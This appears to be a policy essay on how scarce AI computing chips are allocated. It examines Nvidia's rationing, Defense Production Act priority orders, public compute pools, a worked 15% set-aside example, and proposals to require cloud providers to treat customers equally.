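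Even at that price, there may be no GPUs to rent. AWS says it is sold out into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026) on the commentary site Second Order by TKN. A single developer can reserve a lot of capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that one of Anthropic's deals, signed with SpaceX in May, covered more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

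Providers that sell their own AI products also have to decide how much capacity to keep for them. On Microsoft's earnings call in October 2025, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company gave scarce capacity first to products such as its Copilot assistant, its security software and GitHub. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language summary of the call, adds that the cloud unit bore most of the shortage and would have earned more with enough chips. Giving up rental income to supply its own products was an ordinary business decision for Microsoft, but it meant that outside customers were competing for chips with the company they rented them from.

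Teams inside these companies can compete just as hard for chips. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Noam Shazeer, a researcher whose return to Google in 2024 cost the company $2.7 billion. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's computing allocation in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. A public rule about outside customers would not affect such decisions unless it also limited how much capacity a provider may keep for itself.

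### How Nvidia chooses among buyers

Nvidia's allocation of chips among cloud companies determines how much computing capacity most of them can rent out. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company works out forecasts with its customers, then fills purchase orders in the order they arrive. It may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre is not ready. Huang said that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because customers need to rely on a quoted price. He also rejected the suggestion that Nvidia divides its chips among customers to keep neoclouds in business.

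A queue with fixed prices still rations chips, and the readiness test favours companies that already have buildings and power. Nvidia also influences who can afford to join the queue. It began offering AI clouds revenue-sharing and credit support in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*). The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* puts the amount Nvidia had at risk by October at more than $170 billion and compares Nvidia's role to that of a central bank.

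Under the July programme, Nvidia commits to rent capacity in new data centres and guarantees their owners a minimum revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that Nvidia had made this support conditional for some partners, telling them to lease only to customers it approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had then put some deals on hold because partners objected and its own staff worried about antitrust law. Nvidia denied pausing the programme but said that it "continues to evolve" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*).

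Nvidia also screens buyers. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* notes that Huang has always closely watched how the company divides its chips. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia had more than halved its list of approved Asian customers by July. In November it tightened the process for neoclouds everywhere. Faisal, summarising The Information's reporting, writes that neoclouds must now state each customer's capacity needs as well as its name, and that Nvidia can take back chips intended for a data centre that falls behind schedule. Nvidia has not published these requirements and declined to comment.

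There are good commercial reasons for all of this. Chips sitting in a warehouse earn no revenue, and a neocloud that invents customers to get a larger allocation takes chips from one that has real customers. But Nvidia can also see from the customer lists which developers are growing, and a neocloud has no one to appeal to if Nvidia dislikes a name on its list. Even the largest buyers seem wary of Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips* relays a claim that both companies warn Huang before unveiling competing chips, for fear that Nvidia will cut them off. The claim comes from unnamed sources and does not fit easily with Huang's description of a plain queue.

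Nvidia's power over cloud companies also predates the present shortage. Gardizy and Holmes reported in 2023 that Nvidia had asked AWS and other cloud companies to lease it Nvidia-powered servers in their data centres so that it could rent them to AI developers. The cloud companies' bargaining position weakened when demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

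Title I of the Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2024 reporting proposal, already allows the US President to require companies to perform contracts needed for national defence before any others. BIS administers the main regulation under this power, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System.

An authorised official, usually at the Pentagon, puts a rating on a purchase order. A "DO" rating takes precedence over unrated orders, and a "DX" rating, which the government keeps for its most urgent programmes, takes precedence over both. The order must also give a delivery date. A supplier that normally sells the item must accept the order on its usual terms and may not charge more than it charges other customers. If it cannot meet the date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It then reschedules other customers' work, but only as far as necessary. It must also pass the rating on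 to its own suppliers when it orders the parts it needs.

Customers whose orders are delayed by a rated order have little recourse. The Act protects the supplier from damages for delays caused by complying with the rated order, and the government does not compensate the customers. In late 2020 the drug company Horizon ran short of Tepezza, a treatment for thyroid eye disease, because its contract manufacturer had to give priority to Covid-19 vaccines ordered by the government, and patients waited for months. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year, and suppliers can usually fit them in without such disruption.

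The regulation could probably cover cloud services. Its definition of "item" includes services, and a 2012 executive order assigned resources such as food, energy and health supplies to other departments and gave the Commerce Department authority over the rest. The regulation excludes certain communications services, and a cloud company might argue that it provides them, but renting out chips for calculation fits that exception poorly.

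Suppose the Pentagon placed a DO order for 2,000 chips for three months with a provider whose machines were all under contract. If the provider regularly rented out such chips, it would have to accept the order and take the chips from unrated customers of its choice. A developer that had reserved 2,000 chips for a training run might lose all of them and have no claim for damages, although it could presumably stop paying for them.

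A cloud provider would find it harder to use the same order to obtain new chips. The regulation generally requires special permission before a company can use a rating to buy production equipment, and a cloud provider's chips arguably count as such equipment. Without this permission, the provider could not use the Pentagon's rating to get chips from Nvidia ahead of other customers. The restriction would not apply to chips bought for the Pentagon's own data centre, since the chips would be the item ordered.

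An order must also promote national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy production, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. An official at the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security department must determine that the programme behind the order does so. A weapons laboratory would qualify easily, but a university group studying protein folding would find it harder to show a connection to defence. The Act also gives the President a general power to "allocate" materials and services, but the President can use it to control the civilian market for a material only after finding that the material is scarce, that defence depends on it and that the need cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

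No public record shows a rated order for AI computing capacity from a cloud provider, but agencies seldom publicise individual orders, so some may exist. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes how the Pentagon raised the Act in February 2026 during a dispute with Anthropic over the terms on which the military could use its models. The dispute was not about priority for chips, but it showed that officials were willing to apply the Act to an AI company.

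Congress must renew the priority power every few years. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025, and the government has continued to use the Act since. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reports that the President invoked it in June after the conflict with Iran depleted American missile stocks. In November the Pentagon and BIS announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, which Newsroom America lists among actions under the Act. A permanent scheme for allocating compute would still depend on repeated votes in Congress.

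Critics object that the Act gives presidents too much discretion. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever broader definition of national defence. The law professor Dan Farber (2026) approaches the Act differently but agrees about its reach, remarking in *Would You Believe that, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that a truly socialist president would do well to read it carefully. Their concern applies strongly to AI compute, because nearly every use of AI has some connection with defence, and the companies competing for chips also compete for the administration's goodwill.

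### Domestic buyers first

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips over buyers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. To get an export licence, a seller would have had to certify that American customers had been able to buy the chips first, that it had no backlog of orders from them, that the export would not foreseeably delay their orders and that the foreign buyer was not getting better prices or terms.

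The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company did not deprive American customers to serve anyone else. The White House also objected, and negotiators left the measure out of the final defence law that December. Supporters still promote the idea, but the measure does not appear to have been enacted.

The certification about backlogs would have been the hardest to make. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had a shortage of GPUs, and a lasting shortage means a constant backlog. Read strictly, the bill would have blocked exports of any popular chip until the shortage ended. Nvidia could have argued that the chips it offered China were older or weaker models with few American buyers. The outcome would then have depended on whether regulators compared orders for one model or for a whole family. Comparing model by model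 would miss that different models can compete for the same factory capacity and memory.

Parts of the idea survive in regulation. When BIS opened the way for sales of chips such as the H200 to China in January 2026, it required exporters to show that American supply was sufficient and that the sales would not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. It also capped shipments of a chip to China at half the volume sold in the United States, measured in total processing performance. The cap is easier to verify than a promise about backlogs, since an auditor can compare two sales figures. But it gives American buyers priority only indirectly, because they still have no right to any particular chip.

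A startup in Ohio might not gain from either version. A right of first refusal is worth most to buyers who can pay immediately for thousands of chips, which are the hyperscalers and the largest developers. If they bought chips that would otherwise have gone abroad, they might rent them out, which might lower rental prices in the United States a little, or they might keep them for their own products.

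### Capacity reserved for researchers and small firms

Public compute pools are meant for users who cannot outbid the large laboratories. The European Union, the United States and India run very different versions.

| | EuroHPC AI Factories | US National AI Research Resource pilot | IndiaAI compute scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips | Public supercomputing centres | Federal agencies and donating companies | Private clouds chosen by tender |
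| Main users | Startups and small firms, with separate calls for researchers | Researchers and teachers, plus small firms with federal grants | Startups, researchers, students and public bodies |
| Price to the user | Free for eligible innovation projects | Free | About 65 rupees an hour on average, after a subsidy of up to 40% |
| Scale | 19 sites selected by October 2025 | More than 400 research teams served by autumn 2025 | About 38,000 GPUs, with 20,000 more announced in February 2026 |

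EuroHPC is the joint body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Its AI Factories offer users these machines along with technical help. A small company new to supercomputing can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-chip server for 26 days. A more experienced company can request up to 50,000 hours through a fast procedure, and expert reviewers assess larger requests. Applicants must generally be established in a participating country and have a suitable AI project.

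A grant of 50,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit peak provides about 7 × 10²² operations, less than one hundredth of the EU's own threshold for the most capable models. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a specialised one, but not to train a rival to the leading general models. A company that succeeds with its first grant must then win a larger one or find a commercial provider in a market where long contracts have taken most of the chips.

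The American resource, NAIRR, began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Congress never funded anything close to that, and the pilot has depended heavily on donations, including a pledge of $30 million from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Applicants come mainly from universities and non-profit organisations, and a small firm needs an existing federal grant to qualify. This requirement saves NAIRR from judging businesses but excludes most startups. Relying on donations also weakens the public priority, since donors can give less when paying customers want more.

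India has gone furthest in reserving capacity from private providers. The government invites cloud companies to offer chips at a fixed price, admits those that match the lowest acceptable bids, and pays part of the bill for approved users. The government doesn't need to build data centres, and providers have a reason to join because the scheme brings them customers. Approval matters much more than in Europe because some allocations are very large. The startup Sarvam, which the government chose to build an Indian language model, received 4,096 H100s for six months, equal to more than a tenth of the scheme's 38,000 chips. That is nearly 18 million GPU-hours, around 360 times the maximum in EuroHPC's fast procedure and enough to perform more than 10²⁵ operations at 40% utilisation.

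A government has to choose between spreading scarce chips widely and concentrating them in one or two companies. Spreading them supports many experiments, but none near the frontier. Concentrating them gives the chosen companies a real chance of reaching it, but makes the selection committee very powerful. Agencies like to publish the number of teams served, which favours the first approach but is a poor measure of its results. A legislature could better judge whether the pool was too small or too hard to enter if it knew the hours used, the hours refused and how long applicants waited.

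### A 15% set-aside at a provider with 10,000 chips

Governments could also require commercial providers to set aside capacity for eligible users. Suppose a provider has 10,000 chips, with 9,000 under reserved contracts and 1,000 rented by the hour. If a new law requires it to set aside 15%, or 1,500 chips, for researchers and small firms, it will be 500 short even after removing every hourly customer. How it can make up the shortfall depends on how the law treats existing contracts.

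| Design of the rule | Chips available at once | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Override contracts where necessary | 1,500 | All hourly customers, plus reserved customers holding 500 chips |
| Honour contracts and take what is free | 1,000 | All hourly customers, then reserved customers as contracts end |
| 15% of uncommitted chips only | 150 | Some hourly customers |
| 15% of new capacity only | None | Future customers |

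How quickly the second design closes the gap depends on when the reserved contracts end. If they last five years and end at evenly spaced times, 1,800 chips become available each year, and the provider has the missing 500 in a little over three months. But if the provider signed all its contracts last year, as a fast-growing neocloud might have, it will wait four years.

Hourly customers include many of the small firms that the set-aside is supposed to help. A startup that rents 40 chips by the hour could lose them to the set-aside and then have to apply to get them back. If it does not qualify, perhaps because it is too old or its project lacks a research plan, its chips go to a competitor.

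The cost can be estimated from current prices. Faisal gives the hourly rate for an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips, as $7.19 in late November. This estimate assumes that the provider's 10,000 chips are all B300s, that all are busy, and that reserved customers pay 24% to 47% of the hourly rate, the range implied by Cape Fear Advisors' figures. The 1,000 hourly chips would then earn $63 million a year, and 500 reserved chips would earn $8 million to $15 million. Giving all 1,500 away would cost the provider $71 million to $78 million a year, or roughly 24% to 35% of its revenue. The share of revenue lost is larger than the 15% of chips set aside because the set-aside takes the highest-earning chips first.

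If the law protected the provider from damages claims, as the Defense Production Act does, the provider's incentives would reverse. It would prefer to take all 1,500 chips from reserved customers, at a loss of $23 million to $44 million, and keep the profitable hourly business. The customers who lost chips would be those who had paid in advance or helped the provider borrow. A law that overrides contracts therefore has to specify which customers give up chips, and probably in what proportion.

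If eligible users pay the long-contract rate instead of nothing, the provider's loss under the first design falls to between $34 million and $48 million. The government could cover this loss with taxpayers' money. Otherwise the provider absorbs it or raises its prices, and in a shortage it can pass much of the cost on to new customers. The supply of chips is the same in each case, but the cost appears in a public budget only if the government covers it.

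### When a public priority is worth its cost

The case for public priorities is that private allocation ignores some public benefits and shuts out some worthwhile users. A provider has no reason to favour a vaccine project over a chatbot developer who pays slightly more, although the public may have a large interest in the vaccine. Universities cannot prepay 30% of a five-year contract from a three-year grant, and some research, such as independent testing of large companies' models, would never attract investors. A young company may have a better idea than an established one but lack the guarantor that a cloud provider asks for. Higher prices alone would not correct these failures.

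The strongest case for displacing a paying customer is an emergency. A government that urgently needed chips to analyse a cyberattack or an epidemic could hardly wait for contracts to expire, and a three-month rated order would do limited harm. The case for permanent priorities is weaker, because providers can add capacity if they have years to adjust, and a government that wants researchers to have chips can reserve them in advance, as other customers do.

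Favouritism is the main danger in any scheme that depends on judgement. An official who can grant 4,000 chips can determine whether a company succeeds or fails, so applicants will spend effort on winning that official's support. Simple criteria, such as a firm's size, and lotteries among qualified applicants would reduce the danger for small grants. They work badly for large ones, because the aim there is to pick a team that can use the chips. Publishing each recipient's name, the hours granted and the reviewers' reasons, which Nvidia's present system does not do, would at least let rivals and journalists notice a pattern.

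Subsidised chips are also tempting to resell. If an approved startup paid $1 an hour for an H100 when the market price was $2.35, it could make nearly $12 million a year by reselling 1,000 of them. Open resale is easy to forbid, but resale is much harder to detect when a startup runs another company's model on its chips and calls this its own service. EuroHPC's method gives some protection because users submit work to a shared public machine and receive a limited number of hours. A scheme that hands over whole servers needs usage records, progress reports and the right to take chips back. Some resale does no harm. A startup that finishes early should also be able to return its unused hours to the pool without being penalised in its next application.

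The effect of a set-aside on investment depends on the price of the contracts it cuts into. Cape Fear Advisors puts the cost of building AI data centres, spread over five years, at between $8.6 million and $11.4 million per megawatt a year. It puts revenue from a five-year contract at between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. An uncompensated 15% cut would reduce the lowest revenue figure to $8.2 million, which is below the lowest construction cost even before the provider pays for power or staff. The highest would fall to about $15.9 million, which still covers construction. An uncompensated set-aside would therefore most hurt providers that had accepted a low price in return for a secure customer, and lenders would take that into account.

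The Information's November report mentions growing questions about a surplus of AI chips in 2027, and by December some developers were trying to rent out servers they did not need. If a surplus comes, a permanent 15% quota adopted now could leave providers holding chips for eligible users who could rent them more cheaply elsewhere. A rule could instead expire automatically, or apply only while waiting times or rental prices remain above a stated level. Providers should also be free to rent out unclaimed reserved chips to customers who agree to give them up at short notice.

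For most purposes, buying capacity on the open market looks better than commandeering it. The cost is visible, existing customers keep their contracts, and the government can stop buying when the shortage ends. But legislators have to fund the purchases, and they have often preferred to fund pilots. Buying during a shortage also raises the price for everyone else, including startups that fail to get into the government's scheme, so the government would do best to sign its contracts before a shortage begins.

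## Requiring cloud providers to treat customers equally

A reserved share of chips helps only the users a government has chosen. An AI startup that does not qualify must still rent from companies that may be building rival models, and US law does not generally require those companies to treat it as well as they treat their own staff. In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes regulating cloud computing as a utility, much as governments have regulated railways and telephone networks. His proposal includes a draft bill for Congress.

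### Supplier, investor and competitor

Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent chips to AI developers, own stakes in some of them and compete with others. Amazon, for example, rents chips to Anthropic, has invested in it and offers its own AI models. Such a provider loses rental income when it turns away a rival developer, but it may gain more by slowing the rival down.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, studied three of these partnerships. It ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information, and its staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to public reports at the time, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

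In return, the cloud companies received equity or a claim on profits, and a share of some revenue. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the staff call "circular spending". If a provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the provider's chips, the provider has much less than $4 billion at risk. The developers got computing power at a discount. The providers got, to varying degrees, exclusive rights, a say in certain decisions and access to the developers' technical and financial information, which they could use to build competing products.

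The staff listed possible harms as "areas to watch": providers might limit other developers' access to chips, and partners might find it harder to change clouds. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the confidential documents they used covered nothing after September 2024. Ferguson (2025) supported only part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, days before he became the agency's chairman.

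The largest developers have since become less dependent on one cloud. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity in October 2025, and Anthropic now rents from SpaceX as well as from its investors. Small startups don't have this bargaining power. Ramzanali cites a case from the FTC study in which a hyperscaler gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. His shorter summary, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, presents this as a finding about hyperscalers in general, which a single case can't support.

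### What the blueprint would require

Structural separation bars a company from owning both a piece of infrastructure and the businesses that depend on it. Congress imposed it on railways in 1906 because a railway with its own coal mines had reason to serve rival mines badly. Under Ramzanali's bill, a company that rents out servers, or platforms for building software on them, would have 12 months to part with any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or finished software. Amazon would presumably spin off AWS, and the two companies could not share directors or staff. Separation would remove the conflict of interest and stop Amazon from using cloud profits, about 60% of its operating income when Ramzanali wrote, to expand in AI.

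The bill's ban on owning any business that "utilizes" AI covers almost every modern company, including Amazon's shop. The bill also treats anyone with access to a provider's sensitive information or influence over its strategy as a cloud provider, so an AI developer that bought a stake in a neocloud to secure chips might lose the right to build models. But companies that keep all their chips for themselves are exempt. SpaceX could therefore comply by ending its rentals to Anthropic and Google, which would make the shortage worse.

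A neutrality rule would let a provider keep its AI business but not favour it. The provider would have to offer "similarly situated" customers the same access, prices and quality of service, and its own divisions and the companies it invests in would count as customers. The bill forbids giving those divisions and companies priority when supply is limited. It also bans volume discounts, free credits, bundles with unrelated products, fees for moving data out, and the use of customers' private data to compete with them. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing customers and setting priorities. The bill targets opaque pricing as well as self-preference, because private discounts make it hard for customers to compare offers. Injured customers could sue for three times their losses.

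Portability and interoperability rules are meant to make it easier for customers to switch providers. The Vanderbilt summary describes a startup that receives free AWS credits, builds its product with Amazon's tools and then finds that AWS does not offer all the models it wants. To leave, it must rewrite much of its software and pay to move its data. The bill would make the data transfer free and require a federal standards agency to list each year the types of service that must work across providers.

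The other three instruments concern national security. Naming cloud computing as critical infrastructure would help providers and the government share information about threats and prepare for outages. A ban on control by foreign adversaries would apply to stakes of 25% or more. Congress would also order the Commerce Department to complete its 2024 rule on checking foreign customers' identities, but without the reports on large training runs, which are the part most useful for overseeing frontier AI.

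Ramzanali thinks the instruments would work best together but could each work alone. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, he proposes separation only "if necessary", after interoperability and non-discrimination.

### One thousand free chips

Suppose Congress adopts the neutrality rule without separation. A provider has 1,000 H100s about to become available, and both its own model team and a rival startup want all of them for three months. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 per GPU-hour, the rental is worth about $5.1 million.

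Today a provider can give chips to its own team rather than to customers, as Microsoft does with some of its scarce capacity. The bill would require the provider to publish a rule that applied to both groups, but a rule can look neutral and still favour the provider's team.

| Published rule | Likely winner | How the provider could tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price | Model team | The team's payment stays inside the company |
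| Longest commitment | Model team | A five-year promise to its own parent costs the team little |
| First to ask | Whoever hears first | The team learns early when chips will be free |
| In proportion to requests | Both | The team asks for 4,000 chips and gets 800 |
| Lottery | Either | Several internal teams enter |

Price and commitment, the usual ways to ration chips, work worst here because the company is paying itself. A queue is probably the best choice, as long as the provider announces free capacity to everyone at the same time and keeps a log that a regulator can inspect. The startup could also use this log in court. If it had to rent elsewhere for $1 an hour more per chip, it would lose about $2.2 million, and triple damages would be $6.5 million. That is more than the rent at stake, though perhaps less than the value of a three-month lead over a competitor.

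The provider could avoid the queue by never offering the chips for rent. The bill restricts how a provider distributes its cloud products, and chips bought for an internal laboratory are arguably not a cloud product. A workable law would have to specify when a chip enters the common pool, for instance when the provider first rents it out, and limit the provider's ability to withdraw it after that. Even then, the provider could reserve the next chips it buys for its laboratory.

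Separation would close this gap because the model team would belong to another company. But the new cloud company would also need a neutrality rule, since it could still commit most of its chips to its former model team under a five-year contract. Separation also leaves a similar conflict between model developers and the startups that build on their models. Ramzanali and Akhil Rajan have since proposed a neutrality rule for those developers, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends "Net Neutrality for AI"*.

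### What competition rules already require

European and British authorities have concentrated on helping customers leave a provider and have done much less about how providers treat their existing customers.

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud providers of any size, including neoclouds. A customer can switch after at most two months' notice. The old provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than its own costs for the switch, and after that it may charge nothing. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) notes that fees are only one part of moving to another cloud.

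Data transfer fees are a small part of the cost of switching for customers renting AI chips. At 5 cents a gigabyte, moving 500 terabytes costs $25,000, less than 11 hours' rent on 1,000 H100s. A five-year contract is a much larger obstacle. The Data Act does not treat a penalty for ending such a contract early as a switching charge, so a customer with the right to leave may be unable to afford the penalty.

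On 8 December 2026 the Commission made AWS and Azure the first cloud services designated under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large platforms, or "gatekeepers". *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that neither met the usual numerical tests, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Cloud companies mostly sign contracts with businesses, so their individual users are hard to count. The Commission instead relied on the two services' size, long-held position and technical lock-in, which it thinks AI investment is reinforcing. *Clouded Judgment*, from ICLE, a think tank often sceptical of such intervention, argued before the decision that the Commission was confusing gatekeeping with size.

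Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the Digital Markets Act or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. They will have to let customers switch between software services offered through their clouds and move data continuously. The Act also bars them from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. But its duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, not clouds. Unless general competition law forbade it, AWS could still give 1,000 idle chips in Dublin to its own model team ahead of customers. A third Commission inquiry, open since November 2025, is examining whether the Act suits cloud computing, and could usefully start with this gap.

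In 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded after a long investigation that competition in the cloud market was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It had planned to consider AWS and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would have let it write binding rules for each, but in March 2026 it accepted voluntary commitments instead. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, reports that by October both had stopped charging customers to move their data to another provider and had begun linking their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA still wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds, and will review progress in spring 2027. Computer Weekly's *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* calls for commitments that the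 CMA can enforce. The companies have moved fairly quickly so far, perhaps because the CMA could still open a full investigation.

The CMA has also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027. It first wants to examine how Microsoft licenses this software to rival clouds, so the decision could still affect the cloud market.

The United States has no comparable rules. The FTC study created no duties, and Ramzanali's bill does not appear to have been introduced in Congress.

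### What a utility law might cost

Opponents can argue first that the bill would hurt neoclouds, which have grown through the kind of deal it would prohibit, in which one large customer gets special terms and helps to pay for the data centre. Without such deals, a new company might never get started, while Microsoft could still build from its own cash. Ramzanali saw no need to exempt small companies, because he thought they played no meaningful part in the market and that new entrants should meet the same standards. He put the three largest providers' share at 66%, but it has since slipped slightly, to 61% by Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 or 63% by those that Kirkwood cites.

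Neoclouds mainly rent out chips, and few offer the hundreds of other services that tie customers to AWS or Azure. They would benefit if hyperscalers could no longer keep customers with private discounts and credits. Applying the rule only to providers above a certain size would keep most of this benefit without burdening new entrants. Size should be measured by a provider's rental business, since a company like SpaceX can be new to the cloud and still very large.

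Technology may also change faster than the law. High Scalability's *The Cloud is Not a Railroad* rejects the railway comparison and doubts that separation would solve any real problem. The comparison is imperfect because a coal mine often had one railway line nearby, while a developer can send its work to a data centre on another continent. The distinction between a cloud platform and an AI product is already blurred. Amazon's Bedrock lets customers run several companies' models. Ramzanali complains that such services offer too few models, yet his proposed ban on making AI models available, read literally, would force AWS to give up Bedrock.

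These problems affect some instruments more than others. A list of services that must work together needs constant revision, and a mistaken separation of a provider's businesses is very hard to undo. A rule against providers favouring their own businesses could work unchanged for several generations of chips.

The ban on volume discounts is the weakest part of the blueprint, because some discounts reflect real savings. A customer that commits for five years spares the provider the risk of idle chips and helps it borrow more cheaply. The provider in the set-aside example rents out 9,000 B300 chips on long contracts at 24% to 47% of the hourly rate, and 1,000 by the hour at $7.19. A single hourly price that brought in the same revenue would be between $2.27 and $3.76. Hourly customers would save between about half and two-thirds, while long-term customers would pay 11% to 32% more. But without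 a discount, many customers would stop making long commitments, and the provider would have to raise the price to cover the added risk of idle chips.

Ramzanali mainly objects to private discounts tailored to each customer, which a narrower rule could address. Under that rule, the provider would publish its discounts, offer them to anyone who made the same commitment, and justify them by the cost saved. An internal team would get a discount only if it signed an equally binding contract. Auditing these cost claims would take effort, but less than rebuilding the market around a single price.

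American Action Forum's *Dark Clouds Ahead* recommends using existing antitrust law against specific bad practices instead of writing new rules, to preserve the savings that come with scale. This is a reasonable approach to bundling or unfair software licences, where a case can take years and still be worth winning. A startup that needs chips for the next three months cannot wait that long, and it might lose anyway because American courts have become reluctant to impose duties of equal treatment.

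### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

In separate sections, Ramzanali's bill would require providers to serve customers equally and to check their identities, but it does little to reconcile the two requirements. His explanation of the bill limits the equal-treatment rule to customers with a "lawful and reasonable use", but the draft text omits those words.

Requiring equal treatment does not really conflict with a law that requires the provider to refuse a customer. The 1,000 chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the 12 million limit in the November rule. If they are in Malaysia and the rival startup's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the provider needs a licence before handing them over. The startup is therefore not in the same position as a customer for whom no licence is needed. The bill also preserves other laws, which would include export controls.

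A startup whose ownership is unclear is a harder case. The provider may genuinely fear that BIS will punish it for not asking enough questions. It may also want an excuse to turn away a competitor, and an outsider cannot easily tell which motive prevailed. Export controls already give suppliers a reason to refuse more customers than the law requires, as some Nvidia resellers have done. A duty to serve, backed by triple damages, would discourage providers from refusing too readily, but it could also expose an honest provider to penalties whether it accepted or refused the customer.

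One law could impose both duties if it gave a short, closed list of grounds for refusing a customer: a missing licence, failure to prove identity, unpaid bills, a demonstrable threat to the provider's systems, or an order from a regulator. A provider that refused in good faith on one of these grounds, and recorded its evidence, would owe no damages. In doubtful cases, the provider could ask BIS for a ruling within a fixed time. That ruling would bind the FTC, which would help enforce the neutrality rule.

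Regulators need a separate rule on delays, because a provider can shut out a customer by taking too long to check it. Keeping 1,000 H100s idle for a ten-day check would cost the provider about $560,000 in lost rent. The rule could let the provider rent them out by the hour during the check, even to its own model team, as long as the customer kept its place in the queue and got the chips if it passed.

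Screening can also give the provider information that would help its own model team compete with the customer. To verify a large customer, the provider may learn who the customer's investors are, when training will start and how many chips the next model needs. The bill forbids using this information for other business decisions, but violations are hard to prove. It would be safer to have the checks done by a separate compliance office that doesn't report to the model team, or to leave the most sensitive ones to the regulator.

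A refused customer should normally receive the reasons in writing and be able to appeal. The rule must make an exception for active investigations, because an explanation could warn a smuggler to move elsewhere. Banks face the same problem and are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them. During an investigation, the cloud provider could give its reasons only to the regulator, which would then have to review the refusal without waiting for an appeal.

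Some providers may also want to refuse developers that lack adequate safety plans, as Heim and colleagues suggested they might. A closed list of grounds for refusal would not allow this unless the legislature added it. Neutrality would then require the provider to hold its own model team to the same published standard, and to withhold chips from that team when it fell short.

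## Disclosing energy, water and emissions

Environmental disclosure mainly serves people who may never be a provider's customers, such as neighbours who share a water supply with a data centre, households on the same power grid and the officials who plan water and power supplies. Data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 1.5% of the world's total, and ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) cites projections of 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The EU has collected figures from individual sites since 2024, and some American states have recently passed their own reporting laws.

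### Four ratios

Operators usually describe a site's performance with four ratios, each calculated from annual totals. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year.

| Measure | Formula | Hypothetical site |
|---|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Total energy ÷ energy used by computing equipment | 876 GWh ÷ 730 GWh = 1.2 |
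| Water usage effectiveness (WUE) | Litres of fresh water ÷ kilowatt-hours used by computing equipment | 219 million ÷ 730 million = 0.3 |
| Renewable energy factor (REF) | Renewable energy ÷ total energy | 762 GWh ÷ 876 GWh = 0.87 |
| Energy reuse factor (ERF) | Heat reused outside the site ÷ total energy | 88 GWh ÷ 876 GWh = 0.1 |

A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went into computing, with none used for cooling or lost in power conversion. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) puts the European average at about 1.6 and the best that current technology can achieve at about 1.2. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by 25% for the same computing.

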